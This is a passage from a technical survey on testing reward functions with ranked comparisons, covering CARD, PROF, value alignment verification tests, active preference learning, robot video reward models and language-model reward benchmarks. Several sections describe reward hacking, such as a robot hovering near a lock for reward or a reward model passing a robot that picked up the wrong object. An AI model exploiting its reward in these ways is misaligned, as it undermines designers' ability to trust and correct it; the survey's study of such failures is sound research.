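
TPE also depends on correct success labels, and one label in the Lift Cube log is doubtful. The Coder's first two revisions failed TPE, and each time the Evaluator showed the Coder a 104-step trajectory labeled a success and a 200-step trajectory labeled a failure.

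| Code | Trajectory | Return | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | success | −170.1 | −1.64 |
| First revision | failure | −33.4 | −0.17 |
| Second revision | success | −85.0 | −0.82 |
| Second revision | failure | −15.4 | −0.08 |

The failure scores higher whether we compare returns or averages, so the length of the trajectories is not the problem. In the second revision, the Coder halved the penalties for large actions and for the gripper's distance from the cube, left the reward for gripping unchanged, and made the reward for lifting five times as large. The success's return halved exactly, to more than a dozen printed digits, which can happen only if the rewards for gripping and lifting were zero at every step. The reward code therefore never detected the robot gripping or lifting the cube in the "successful" trajectory.

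The failed trajectory's return rose by more than the smaller penalties can explain, so the robot in that trajectory must have gripped or lifted the cube at some point. Either the success label was wrong or the stored data did not match what had happened in the simulator. The Coder's analysis still assumed that the successful robot had received the lifting reward near the end, and the Coder kept adjusting the weights.

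The second revision is also the code that Sun and colleagues present as CARD's output for Lift Cube. This code fails TPE when they run a third round, but the main experiments stop before that test. If the Lift Cube agents in the main results were trained on this code, TPE would have rejected a reward function that performed at least about as well as those from the other automated methods.

### Failures left over from earlier code

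Even correctly labeled stored trajectories can miss flaws in new reward code, because they come from agents trained on earlier versions. In Door Unlock, the final revision rewards the robot for every step its gripper is close to the lock, with a bonus that depends on how far the gripper is open. Earlier agents trained on a different gripping reward, so the stored failures may not include one that exploits the new version. The final revision also checks whether the door is unlocked using positions and how far the gripper is open, instead of the simulator's flag. A robot might satisfy this rule without unlocking the door, but earlier agents weren't rewarded for doing so.

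Passing the test shows that the new code ranks old mistakes correctly. If CARD trains another agent, any new exploit that the success flag counts as a failure is added to the stored trajectories, and later revisions must rank it below the successes. The final revision does not go through this process.

A designer can fill part of the gap by writing an exploit trajectory for each new or revised reward component, much as testers of coding tasks use known cheats. For Door Unlock, one such trajectory would move the gripper close to the lock and keep it there until the episode ends.

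### Screening without success flags

Some later systems still train agents before comparing reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which trains an agent on every candidate and then chooses among the candidates using performance measures written by a language model.

Ma and colleagues screened candidate reward functions before training agents to win races in Gran Turismo 7 with good sportsmanship. No success flag measures sportsmanship, so they had a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, compare pairs of trained agents. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained agents on the five with the highest TAC on the comparisons collected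 so far. A full training run takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4s. The researchers trained each candidate's agent for a fifth as long, so rejecting a candidate saved about two days.

Ma and colleagues compared average reward per step, as CARD does, because their clips varied in length. Averaging is easier to defend here than in CARD because they treat racing as close to a task that never ends, where a higher average means a higher return in the long run.

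All ten of their searches produced agents that stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track, and three beat GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained on an expert-written reward. When they generated and trained only one candidate per round, eight of ten stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. The screening probably contributed little to this improvement. Each round added only ten comparisons, so only 30 were available in the last of the four rounds, and TAC needed about 100 to become a useful predictor. A more likely explanation is that they trained five agents per round and kept the best.

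*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as CARD, selects reward code without any training. It uses existing recordings of robots, one expert trajectory, and 10,000 copies of that trajectory with random noise added to the observations and actions. A candidate's score is the average of the share of existing recordings that do not outscore the expert trajectory and the share of noisy copies that score lower than it. PROF compares returns rather than averages, and it keeps the candidate with the best score rather than the latest one.

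Agents trained on PROF's rewards did slightly better overall than agents trained on the true rewards. Their scores totaled 725 versus 692 on nine walking and running datasets, and 409 versus 378 on six maze datasets.

A useless reward function can get a perfect score from PROF, because PROF allows a 1% margin in the expert's favour. Suppose a reward function gives 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. All HalfCheetah episodes have the same length, so every trajectory then has the same return. The margin puts the expert's threshold 1% above that return, so every noisy copy counts as worse than the expert and the score is perfect. Without the margin, the noisy copies would tie with the expert, and the score would be 0.5.

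Extra rounds of revision eventually made PROF's agents worse. The best results came after one round for walking and running and after two for the mazes. PROF keeps all its earlier candidates, so the best score never falls as it adds new ones. The later reward functions therefore scored at least as well as the earlier ones but produced worse agents, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to reward hacking.

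## Choosing a small set of comparisons that settles the question

A large constraint set may contain only a few independent tests. For example, PROF compared an expert trajectory with 10,000 noisy copies of itself, but a reward function that ranks the first hundred copies correctly will probably rank most of the others correctly too. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a designer can work out exactly which comparisons restrict the weights and which are redundant.

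### A region of acceptable weights

Suppose a driving reward has two features, distance covered and number of collisions, with weights w₁ and w₂. The return of a drive is then

return = w₁ × distance + w₂ × collisions

With a discount factor, the designer discounts each step's features before adding them up. Suppose three drives have the (distance, collisions) totals finish (10, 0), idle (0, 0) and crash (5, 1). Each comparison becomes a linear inequality when the designer subtracts the worse drive's totals from the better drive's.

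| Comparison | Difference in totals | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finish above idle | (10, 0) | w₁ > 0 |
| Idle above crash | (−5, −1) | w₂ < −5·w₁ |
| Finish above crash | (5, −1) | w₂ < 5·w₁ |

On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, the boundary of each condition is a straight line through the origin, and the acceptable weights are all on one side of it, in a region called a half-space. Weights that satisfy every comparison lie where the half-spaces overlap, which here is a narrow wedge. The wedge includes the weights (1, −6) but not (1, −4), which give the crash a higher return (1) than the parked car (0). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so only their direction from the origin matters, and the wedge covers about 11 of the 360 degrees.

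The third comparison adds nothing, because its difference is the sum of the other two: (10, 0) + (−5, −1) = (5, −1). Therefore, any weights that satisfy the first two comparisons also satisfy the third. Here we could have seen that without the features, since finishing beats idling and idling beats crashing.

Other redundancies are harder to spot. Ranking idle above a crash after 3 units requires w₂ < −3·w₁, which already follows from the first two comparisons, even though no comparison ranks the two crashes against each other. Ranking idle above a crash after 9 units requires w₂ < −9·w₁, which doesn't follow from them and makes the comparison with the earlier crash redundant. So for a reward of this form, a crash just before the destination is a stricter test than the halfway crash in the driving audit.

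### Finding redundant comparisons with a linear program

With more features and hundreds of comparisons, a designer can find redundancies with linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first scale the inequalities to a common size and remove duplicates. They then check whether each inequality follows from the others, removing any that does before checking the next.

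To check "finish above crash", the program minimises 5·w₁ − w₂ subject to the other two inequalities, with each weight kept between −1 and 1 so that the minimum is finite. The minimum is 0, so no weights that satisfy the other two comparisons can make the expression negative, and the comparison is redundant. For "idle above crash", the program minimises −5·w₁ − w₂ and finds −6, at weights of (1, 1). These weights reward collisions and would pass without this comparison. Linear programs allow ties, so the final test should still check the strict inequalities.

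In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, an agent in a grid of six cells should take a detour around a grey cell on its way to the goal. They write an inequality for every alternative action in every cell, and these reduce to two. White cells must not have a positive reward, and the grey cell's penalty must be at least 2.539 times a white cell's.

An earlier method chose demonstrations by how much they shrank the region's volume, which it estimated by scattering random points and counting how many fell inside. With many features, the region is so small that most points miss it, and the method stops too early. Brown and Niekum compared it with their method, which repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most non-redundant inequalities not yet covered. On grids with eight features, volume estimates with ten million points took almost three hours, and the resulting agents chose a wrong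 action in 19% of states. Brown and Niekum's method took about a second, and its agents chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states.

### A driver's test for agents

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses the same geometry to build a "driver's test" for agents. It defines an agent as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function from every state, and as approximately aligned if its return from every state is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

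They mostly consider rational agents, which always choose the best action according to their own reward function. A rational agent is aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the human's. It isn't enough for the right policy to be optimal under the agent's reward function, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

The tester computes the optimal policy under the human's reward function and pairs each optimal action with each worse action available in the same state. For both actions, the tester calculates the expected feature totals if the agent follows the optimal policy afterwards. Each pair gives one inequality, which requires the agent's weights to give the optimal action a strictly higher return than the worse one. The tester then removes the redundant inequalities, and any rational agent that satisfies the rest is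 certain to be aligned.

This is a weaker requirement than ranking all the trajectories correctly. If finish, idle and crash are an agent's only options, the test requires finish to beat the other two but doesn't compare idle with crash. The weights (1, −1) pass, although they give crash a return of 4 and idle a return of 0. About 47% of all weight directions pass, compared with 3% for the full ordering. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues criticised the focus on optimal policies because it ignores how an agent behaves while it is still learning. An agent that cannot yet finish would learn from the weights (1, −1) that crashing is better than idling. The definition does cover the comparison between idle and crash if some state, such as a blocked road, leaves only those two options.

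An aligned agent can also fail the test. Suppose the human considers two routes equally good, while the agent's reward function ranks one first and the other below a bad route. The agent will always take a good route, but it fails because the test requires both good routes to score higher than the bad one.

### What to ask the agent

The number of questions depends on what the agent can answer. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

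| Question | Number needed | Can the test be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| What are your feature weights? | 1 | yes |
| What is your reward in this state? | at most k | yes |
| What return do you expect from this state or action? | at most k × (d + 1) | yes |
| Which of these two trajectories do you prefer? | depends on the region | yes |
| What would you do in this state? | no finite number is enough | no |

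A tester who can ask about rewards or expected returns can solve for the weights from the answers. A preference question asks which of two trajectories an agent prefers, so it is an ordering constraint put to an agent instead of a reward function. A test made of these questions is exact if every set of weights that gives the right answers lies inside the aligned region. In one grid, where an agent should reach a goal without stepping into water, two questions are enough. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and the other checks that it would rather walk on land than in water.

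Questions about actions can't give certainty because an agent that chooses at random may pass by luck. With two actions per question, such an agent passes ten questions about once in 1,000 attempts.

The exact tests also work only if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester and the agent share, and if the tester knows the right weights. A designer testing a hand-written formula can read its weights, so needs only the first row. The second row is useful for reward code that the designer can run but not read.

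When the agent answers only questions about actions, Brown and colleagues use three approximate tests:

- The critical-state test asks what the agent would do wherever the best action is much better than the average one.
- The set-cover test finds a few trajectories that together cover the non-redundant inequalities, then asks for the agent's action at every state along them.
- The region test asks only about the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities.

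One experiment applied the tests to misaligned agents in random grids. Asking for weights or trajectory preferences caught every agent. The set-cover test caught nearly all of them, and the region test needed fewer questions but let more through. The critical-state test needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the number of features stayed the same. Since every agent was misaligned, the experiment measured false positives (misaligned agents that pass) but not false negatives (aligned agents that fail).

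### Choosing the next comparison

All these tests assume that the tester knows the right weights. More often, a person can compare two drives but can't say how heavily to penalize a hard brake. Active preference learning estimates the weights from such comparisons and uses the answers so far to choose which two drives to compare next.

Suppose a reward gives 1 per unit of distance and subtracts p for each hard brake, where p is between 0 and 16. The designer can ask a person whether they would accept one hard brake to travel x units further. If the person refuses, p is above x. Asking with x = 8 halves the range whatever the answer, and four questions chosen this way narrow it to a width of 1. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, extended this idea to many weights by choosing the question that removes the most volume from the set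 of possible weights. In simulated driving, their method approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) offers a proof that even random comparisons shrink the region exponentially. Exponential shrinkage requires each comparison to keep removing a similar share of what is left. But once the designer knows that p is between 4 and 5, only one in 16 random values of x from the original range would reveal anything new.

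Removing volume is not the only consideration, because people give unreliable answers when two drives are nearly equal in value. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a method that takes this into account by choosing the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of weights that fit the answers so far.
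2. For each candidate pair, predict how likely a person with each set of weights would be to prefer the first trajectory.
3. Average the predictions and calculate how uncertain the answer is, measured in bits. This is the first term.
4. Calculate the uncertainty separately for each set of weights and take the average. This is the second term.
5. Ask the question with the largest difference, update the sample with the answer and repeat.

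Suppose only two sets of weights, A and B, remain, and they are equally likely. Each percentage is how often a person with those weights would prefer the first trajectory.

| Pair | With weights A | With weights B | First term | Second term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, but A and B disagree | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Clear, and A and B agree | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Too close to call | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

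Only the first pair is worth asking about. If the person prefers the first trajectory, the probability of A rises from 50% to 95%. A method that used only the first term would score the close pair just as high, even though the answer would not change the probability of A.

Brown and Niekum's benchmark suggests that the difference matters in practice. An expert answered each query with a demonstration rather than a comparison. Querying the state where the best action was most uncertain ended up no better than querying at random, while choosing queries by information gain did better in later queries.

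### From a hundred answers to six questions

Brown and colleagues used information gain to build a driving test from the preferences of a simulated person with a hidden reward function. They collected up to 100 answers and removed duplicates, then pairs whose estimated returns differed by less than ε, and finally redundant inequalities. They dropped the close pairs because an approximately aligned agent might get them wrong. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these needed only six of the 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

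However, a reward function counted as aligned in this experiment if it ranked the drives correctly in all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result shows that six questions can stand in for a much larger set of the same kind, but not that an agent trained on a passing reward function would drive well. Many of the questions compare two poor drives, so a reward function can fail the test even if its best policy is the right one. When the researchers generated random questions instead, the test became so strict that almost no reward function passed.

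A pilot study with the researchers' own preferences reached an accuracy of at most 72%. The researchers aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned reward functions, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and the false positive and false negative rates must have averaged about 28%. Raising ε removed questions and let more reward functions pass. This improved accuracy until ε reached about 1, after which it added more false positives than it removed false negatives. The right ε depends on which error is worse, and in a safety test, passing a misaligned agent is usually worse than failing an aligned one. The labels were also rough, because the researchers called a reward function aligned if a single optimal drive looked reasonable.

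### Comparisons from more than one environment

No drive on an empty road includes a collision, so even unlimited comparisons there cannot test the collision weight. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If another environment allows feature differences that the first cannot produce, some wrong weights will satisfy every comparison in the first environment but fail in the other.

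Their algorithm first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then picks the feedback within them. In simple grids, rewards learned from its choices led to optimal behaviour in layouts held back from training, while rewards learned from the same number of randomly chosen queries led to worse behaviour. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, random comparisons worked particularly poorly because two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The algorithm requires the true reward function as an input, so it can help build a test but can't be used to find out what a person wants.

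### When the reward is a neural network

When the reward function is a neural network, a trajectory's return is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so a comparison no longer defines a half-space in the network's weights. Two networks may both satisfy every comparison while a network with the average of their weights fails one, and a linear program can't identify the redundant comparisons.

Some comparisons are still redundant because they follow from the order alone. If a network ranks finish above idle and idle above crash, it must rank finish above crash. For a complete ranking of 12 trajectories without ties, the 11 pairs of neighbours are enough for a pass-or-fail test, and the other 55 pairs are redundant. But the designer can no longer draw conclusions about trajectories outside the ranking. With the weighted formula, a correctly ranked crash after 5 units guaranteed the right result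 for a crash after 3 units. A network could rank the first correctly and the second incorrectly, so the designer has to test both.

Brown and colleagues note that a neural network can supply the features if its final layer is a weighted sum. The designer can then freeze the earlier layers and apply the linear methods to the last one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) proposes learning the features from preferences as well, because good ones are hard to write by hand. The guarantees apply only while the features stay fixed, and they don't help if the features omit something important, such as a collision the network cannot detect.

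*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The reward can then be a curved function of the features, and the method can still choose its questions actively. However, there is no longer a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weights, so a short list of comparisons can make a reward function more probable but can't prove it right.

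Information gain can also be computed without a weighted sum, from a sample of plausible reward functions. A designer could train several networks on the same answers and ask about pairs that they rank differently with high confidence. Networks trained on the same data may share a mistake, though, and this method would never select the pairs that reveal it.

Brown and colleagues also prove a result for any reward function that depends only on the state, including a neural network. The tester builds two artificial environments where the agent can either stay in its current state forever or gamble on moving permanently to the best or the worst state. With rewards rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the correct value of the current state might be 0.6. An agent that stays when the gamble has a 55% chance of success, but gambles when the chance is 65%, must value the state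 between 0.55 and 0.65. If its values are this accurate for every state, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent loses at most 10 of a possible 100 points of return in any environment with the same states.

This test uses only two queries, but each one requires the agent's action in every state. That is feasible in a small grid. A network that scores camera images has far too many possible inputs to check this way, so its designer has to choose which behaviours to compare.

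## Ranking failed and successful robot videos

Several recent reward models for robots are neural networks that score how well a robot in a video is following an instruction, such as "put the orange cup on the red plate". One network can score any task that someone can describe, so nobody has to write a reward function for each task. Ordering tests for these models usually compare failed and successful attempts at the same task.

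### Frame scores, final scores and returns

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that gives every frame a score from 0 to 1 for progress so far. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives a whole episode one score based only on its final state, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for meeting every requirement. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that scores progress frame by frame, estimates whether the task is complete and, given two videos, predicts which one is better.

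With a single score per episode, ranking by score and by undiscounted return gives the same result. With a score for every frame, the two rankings can differ, because the return adds up all the frame scores. Suppose each robot's progress rises by 0.02 per step and success ends the episode. One robot finishes at step 50. Another reaches 0.9 and hovers there until step 128, the time limit in ReWiND's simulated tasks. A third also hovers at 0.9 but finishes on the last step.

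| Robot | Final score | Return | Return with a success bonus of 200 | The same, discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 50 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 225.5 | 139.3 |
| Hovers and never finishes | 0.9 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 47.4 |
| Hovers, then finishes at step 128 | 1.0 | 95.5 | 295.5 | 102.7 |

The final scores are in the right order, but without a bonus the robot that finishes quickly has the lowest return. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus of 200 for success, which is more than a failing robot could collect in 128 steps. The bonus depends on a separate success signal, which in their real-robot experiments came from a person. Even with the bonus, if returns are not discounted, a robot gets the highest return by hovering before it finishes, as in the CARD example. A model can therefore do well in a ranking test based on final scores and still depend on the rest of the problem specification.

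### Making failures out of successes

Most large collections of robot recordings consist of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these may learn that progress rises as time passes, whatever the robot does. Researchers therefore turn successful recordings into failures.

The simplest way to make a failed video from a successful one is to cut it short. Lee and colleagues end each successful video at an early, middle or late point and keep the same instruction. The shortened video gets a score from 1 to 4, and a vision-language model checks that the score fits what the video shows.

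Zhang and colleagues play part of the video backwards. If a robot approaches a cup and grasps it, reversing the last few frames makes it look as if the robot has dropped the cup. In a video of 100 frames, they might keep the first 60 and then add the last 20 of those in reverse. The target score rises to 0.60 and falls back to 0.40, so the model learns that progress can be lost. They sometimes reverse only the last three frames, to imitate an attempt that nearly succeeds. Liang and colleagues also use reversed videos, ranking each one below its forward version.

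The third method keeps the video and changes the instruction. Zhang and colleagues pair a video with an unrelated instruction and set its progress to 0. This can be too harsh, since a robot that puts a cup in a box has done part of the work of putting it on a plate. Lee and colleagues generate instructions that deserve different scores:

1. GPT-5 mini, a general vision-language model, describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
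2. It plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. A smaller language model writes the instructions one at a time.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the whole set. If the scores are inconsistent, the process starts again.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot.

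### Attempts by half-trained agents

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on 17 Meta-World tasks that were not used to train it. For each task, they trained an agent from scratch and saved videos of two failures, two near-successes and two successes from different stages of the agent's training, for a total of 102 videos. They ranked the three groups by average reward and measured agreement with the correct order using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

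The ReWiND paper compares its model with several others. LIV is an earlier robot reward model, fine-tuned here on the same demonstrations. Video-Language Critic (VLC) learns to score later frames above earlier ones. GVL gives a general model (here Google's Gemini) the frames in shuffled order and asks it how much progress each one shows.

| Model | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Ranking of failures, near-successes and successes |
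|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GVL with Gemini | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| VLC | 0.62 | −0.18 |

ReWiND's correlation of 0.82 is equivalent to ranking the three groups perfectly in 11 tasks and swapping two neighbouring groups in the other six. VLC was second best at following progress in successful videos but ranked the three groups worse than chance, a failure that tests on successful videos alone would have missed.

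As with CARD's stored failures, the videos may not include exploits of the model being tested.

### Accurate scores in the wrong order

RoboRewardBench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published with their model, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. People checked every score. A thousand episodes come from RoboArena, a collection in which people scored robots' attempts, including real failures. The rest come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of successful demonstrations, so any failures among them are artificial.

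The benchmark measures the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, so lower is better. Of 22 models, the larger version of RoboReward did best, with an error of 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, GPT-5 had 0.811, and the smaller version of RoboReward had 0.845. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.906. On the RoboArena episodes, both versions of RoboReward beat all the leading general models, with errors of 0.768 and 0.806 compared with 0.862 for GPT-5 mini.

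A model can have a small average error and still rank attempts poorly. Suppose three attempts should score 3, 4 and 5. A model that gives each of them a 4 has an average error of only 0.67, but it ties them. Scoring them 2, 3 and 4 instead raises the average error to 1.0 but ranks them correctly.

Liang and colleagues tested rankings on failed, suboptimal and successful attempts that they recorded at three universities. No model in the comparison had trained on these recordings, and three of the six embodiments (types of robot, plus human hands) were new to Robometer. (The test set has 976 videos according to the main text, but 571 according to the appendix.) They ranked attempts at the same task by final score and measured agreement with the correct order using Kendall's tau-a. Unlike the version used for TAC, this version counts a tie as halfway between right and wrong.

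| Model | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Ranking by final score |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |

(The text gives Robometer's ranking score as 0.66.) If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The larger RoboReward model is clearly more accurate than the smaller one on RoboRewardBench, but its ranking score here is slightly lower. Both RoboReward models give only whole-number scores, so ties may account for part of the gap between their ranking scores and Robometer's.

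ReWiND's ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.01, probably because the surroundings were unfamiliar. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the model had trained on demonstrations of other tasks in the same simulator. When they left those demonstrations out of training, the score dropped to 0.18.

How well a general model ranks videos also depends on how it is asked, so GVL's low score doesn't mean that general models can't do it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a general model two attempts and has it rate each on a 20-level scale. It then averages all 20 levels, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each, instead of taking only the most likely one. Two attempts with the same most likely rating can therefore still get different scores. In a test on coding tasks, ordinary ratings tied on 27% of pairs. On pairs from RoboRewardBench, the method chose the better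 attempt 87.4% of the time without additional training. That would correspond to a tau-a of about 0.75, though on different pairs from Liang and colleagues'.

### Do artificial failures resemble real ones?

Training on artificial failures had mixed results on RoboRewardBench. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without them, its error over the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But most of the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena come from the same methods as those in the training data, so the version trained with artificial failures had already seen this kind. On RoboArena's natural failures, the error was 0.797 without the artificial examples and 0.806 with them. Both versions had trained on more than 7,000 other RoboArena episodes, which may be why the artificial examples didn't help there.

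The ranking tests are better evidence because their failures came from real attempts. Reversing videos raised ReWiND's ranking score from 0.56 to 0.82. When Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer only to predict progress, it scored 0.31. Adding comparisons, but no recorded failures, raised this to 0.54, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Training on artificial failures seems to help a model rank real ones, and adding recorded failures helps further.

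The score also depends on the kind of failure. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the full version of Robometer scored 0.92. Liang and colleagues had produced the failures for both training and testing the same way, by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the robot's actions. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer scored only 0.44 at first, and 0.80 after further training on that collection.

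The artificial failures are limited because they are all made from videos of a competent demonstrator. A shortened video shows skilled behaviour that stops early, a reversed one shows the behaviour being undone, and a changed instruction turns it into skilled work on another task. A robot trained to maximise the score might, for example, hold a cup between the camera and the plate so that the cup appears to be on the plate. No demonstrator would do this, so none of the three methods would produce a video of it.

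Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some reversed videos show physically impossible events, but argue that this is harmless because a robot will never produce them. That argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't address failures that a robot can produce but that are missing from the training data. Liang and colleagues warn that their model may miss rare failures, and that it can't detect a weak grip until the effects are visible.

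### Robots trained on the scores

The clearest evidence that better ranking helps comes from Liang and colleagues, who compared versions of their own model. On two LIBERO tasks, robots learned fastest with the version that ranked failures best. They needed between a quarter and a half as much experience as when they were rewarded only for success. The versions differed only in their training, so the size or design of the network can't explain the result, but the comparison covered only two tasks.

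Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of agents trained on it in three simulated tasks. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials of each.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
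| A person's judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

In ReWiND, the agents' success only partly matched the video rankings. ReWiND's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts on eight new Meta-World tasks, about twice the rate for VLC, and an hour of practice on real robots raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%. But VLC's agents did better in simulation than those trained with the fine-tuned LIV, even though LIV had ranked the videos much better. The success bonus, which every method received, may explain this. It puts successes above failures however the video model ranks them, so the model only has to guide the robot towards the goal, and VLC was better than LIV at following progress.

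A wrong ranking does more damage when the same model also decides whether the robot has succeeded. Liang and colleagues used RoboReward this way on a real arm and found that it often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The episode then ended early, and training reinforced the mistake. This fits the definition of reward hacking, although they describe it only as a failure of the reward model. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% on a one-stage task, compared with 85% using Robometer. On a two-stage task it stayed at 20%, compared with 70% using Robometer. RoboReward made this mistake even though its training data included artificial versions of it, in which videos were paired with the wrong instruction.

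When Zhang and colleagues reduced a penalty that kept a robot close to its original behaviour, the robot pushed a cup with its arm instead of picking it up. They attribute this to the robot settling for a second-best solution. Applying Ng's test to one video of pushing and one of lifting would help to show whether the fault was in the reward or in the learning.

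## Preference benchmarks for language-model reward models

A reward model for a language model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. The prompt and response together are the trajectory, and the score is the return. The prompt acts as the starting state, so a fair ordering test compares only responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Most of these reward models use the Bradley-Terry model and learn only from score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would change neither the training loss nor any test result.

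Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for these models, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen response higher, and its accuracy is the share of items it passes.

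### How the benchmarks build their comparisons

Many early tests paired a response from a strong language model with one from a weaker model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can pass such tests by favouring the strong model's style. In their own benchmark, GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both right and wrong. For chat prompts, they had it add factual errors to correct answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong. In the safety category, the right response is to refuse harmful requests but give helpful answers to harmless questions that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

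The two responses may differ by a single word. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct response says "superposition" where the wrong one says "entanglement". One reward model narrowly passed, giving 4.48 to the correct response and 4.47 to the wrong one, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of four responses, one of which is right, in five of its six categories. The right response has to outscore the other three, so each group sets three ordering constraints that must all hold. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair. Three independent guesses would all succeed only 12.5% of the time, but these comparisons share the right response, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Other benchmarks use larger groups. PPE Correctness, for example, has 32 responses to each of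 2,555 prompts, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 come from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues wanted new prompts because many reward-model benchmarks contain prompts from the tests that developers later use to evaluate the trained language model. Scores on the benchmark and the final test may then agree only because the two share prompts.

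The sixth category, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. The order is correct, but red and green are 3 points apart, while green is only 1 point above brown. A language model trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

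### Scores in 2026

When RewardBench 2 came out, leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The table shows part of a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*, which uses a general language model as the judge.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 25% | 50% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.6% |
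| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% | 91.5% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9% | 84.2% |

Larger models don't always do better. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table scores below both of the 8-billion-parameter ones, and Skill-RM scores lower with the larger of its two judges. The top score on RewardBench 2 is less than a percentage point above the leading score in 2025, which was 84.1%.

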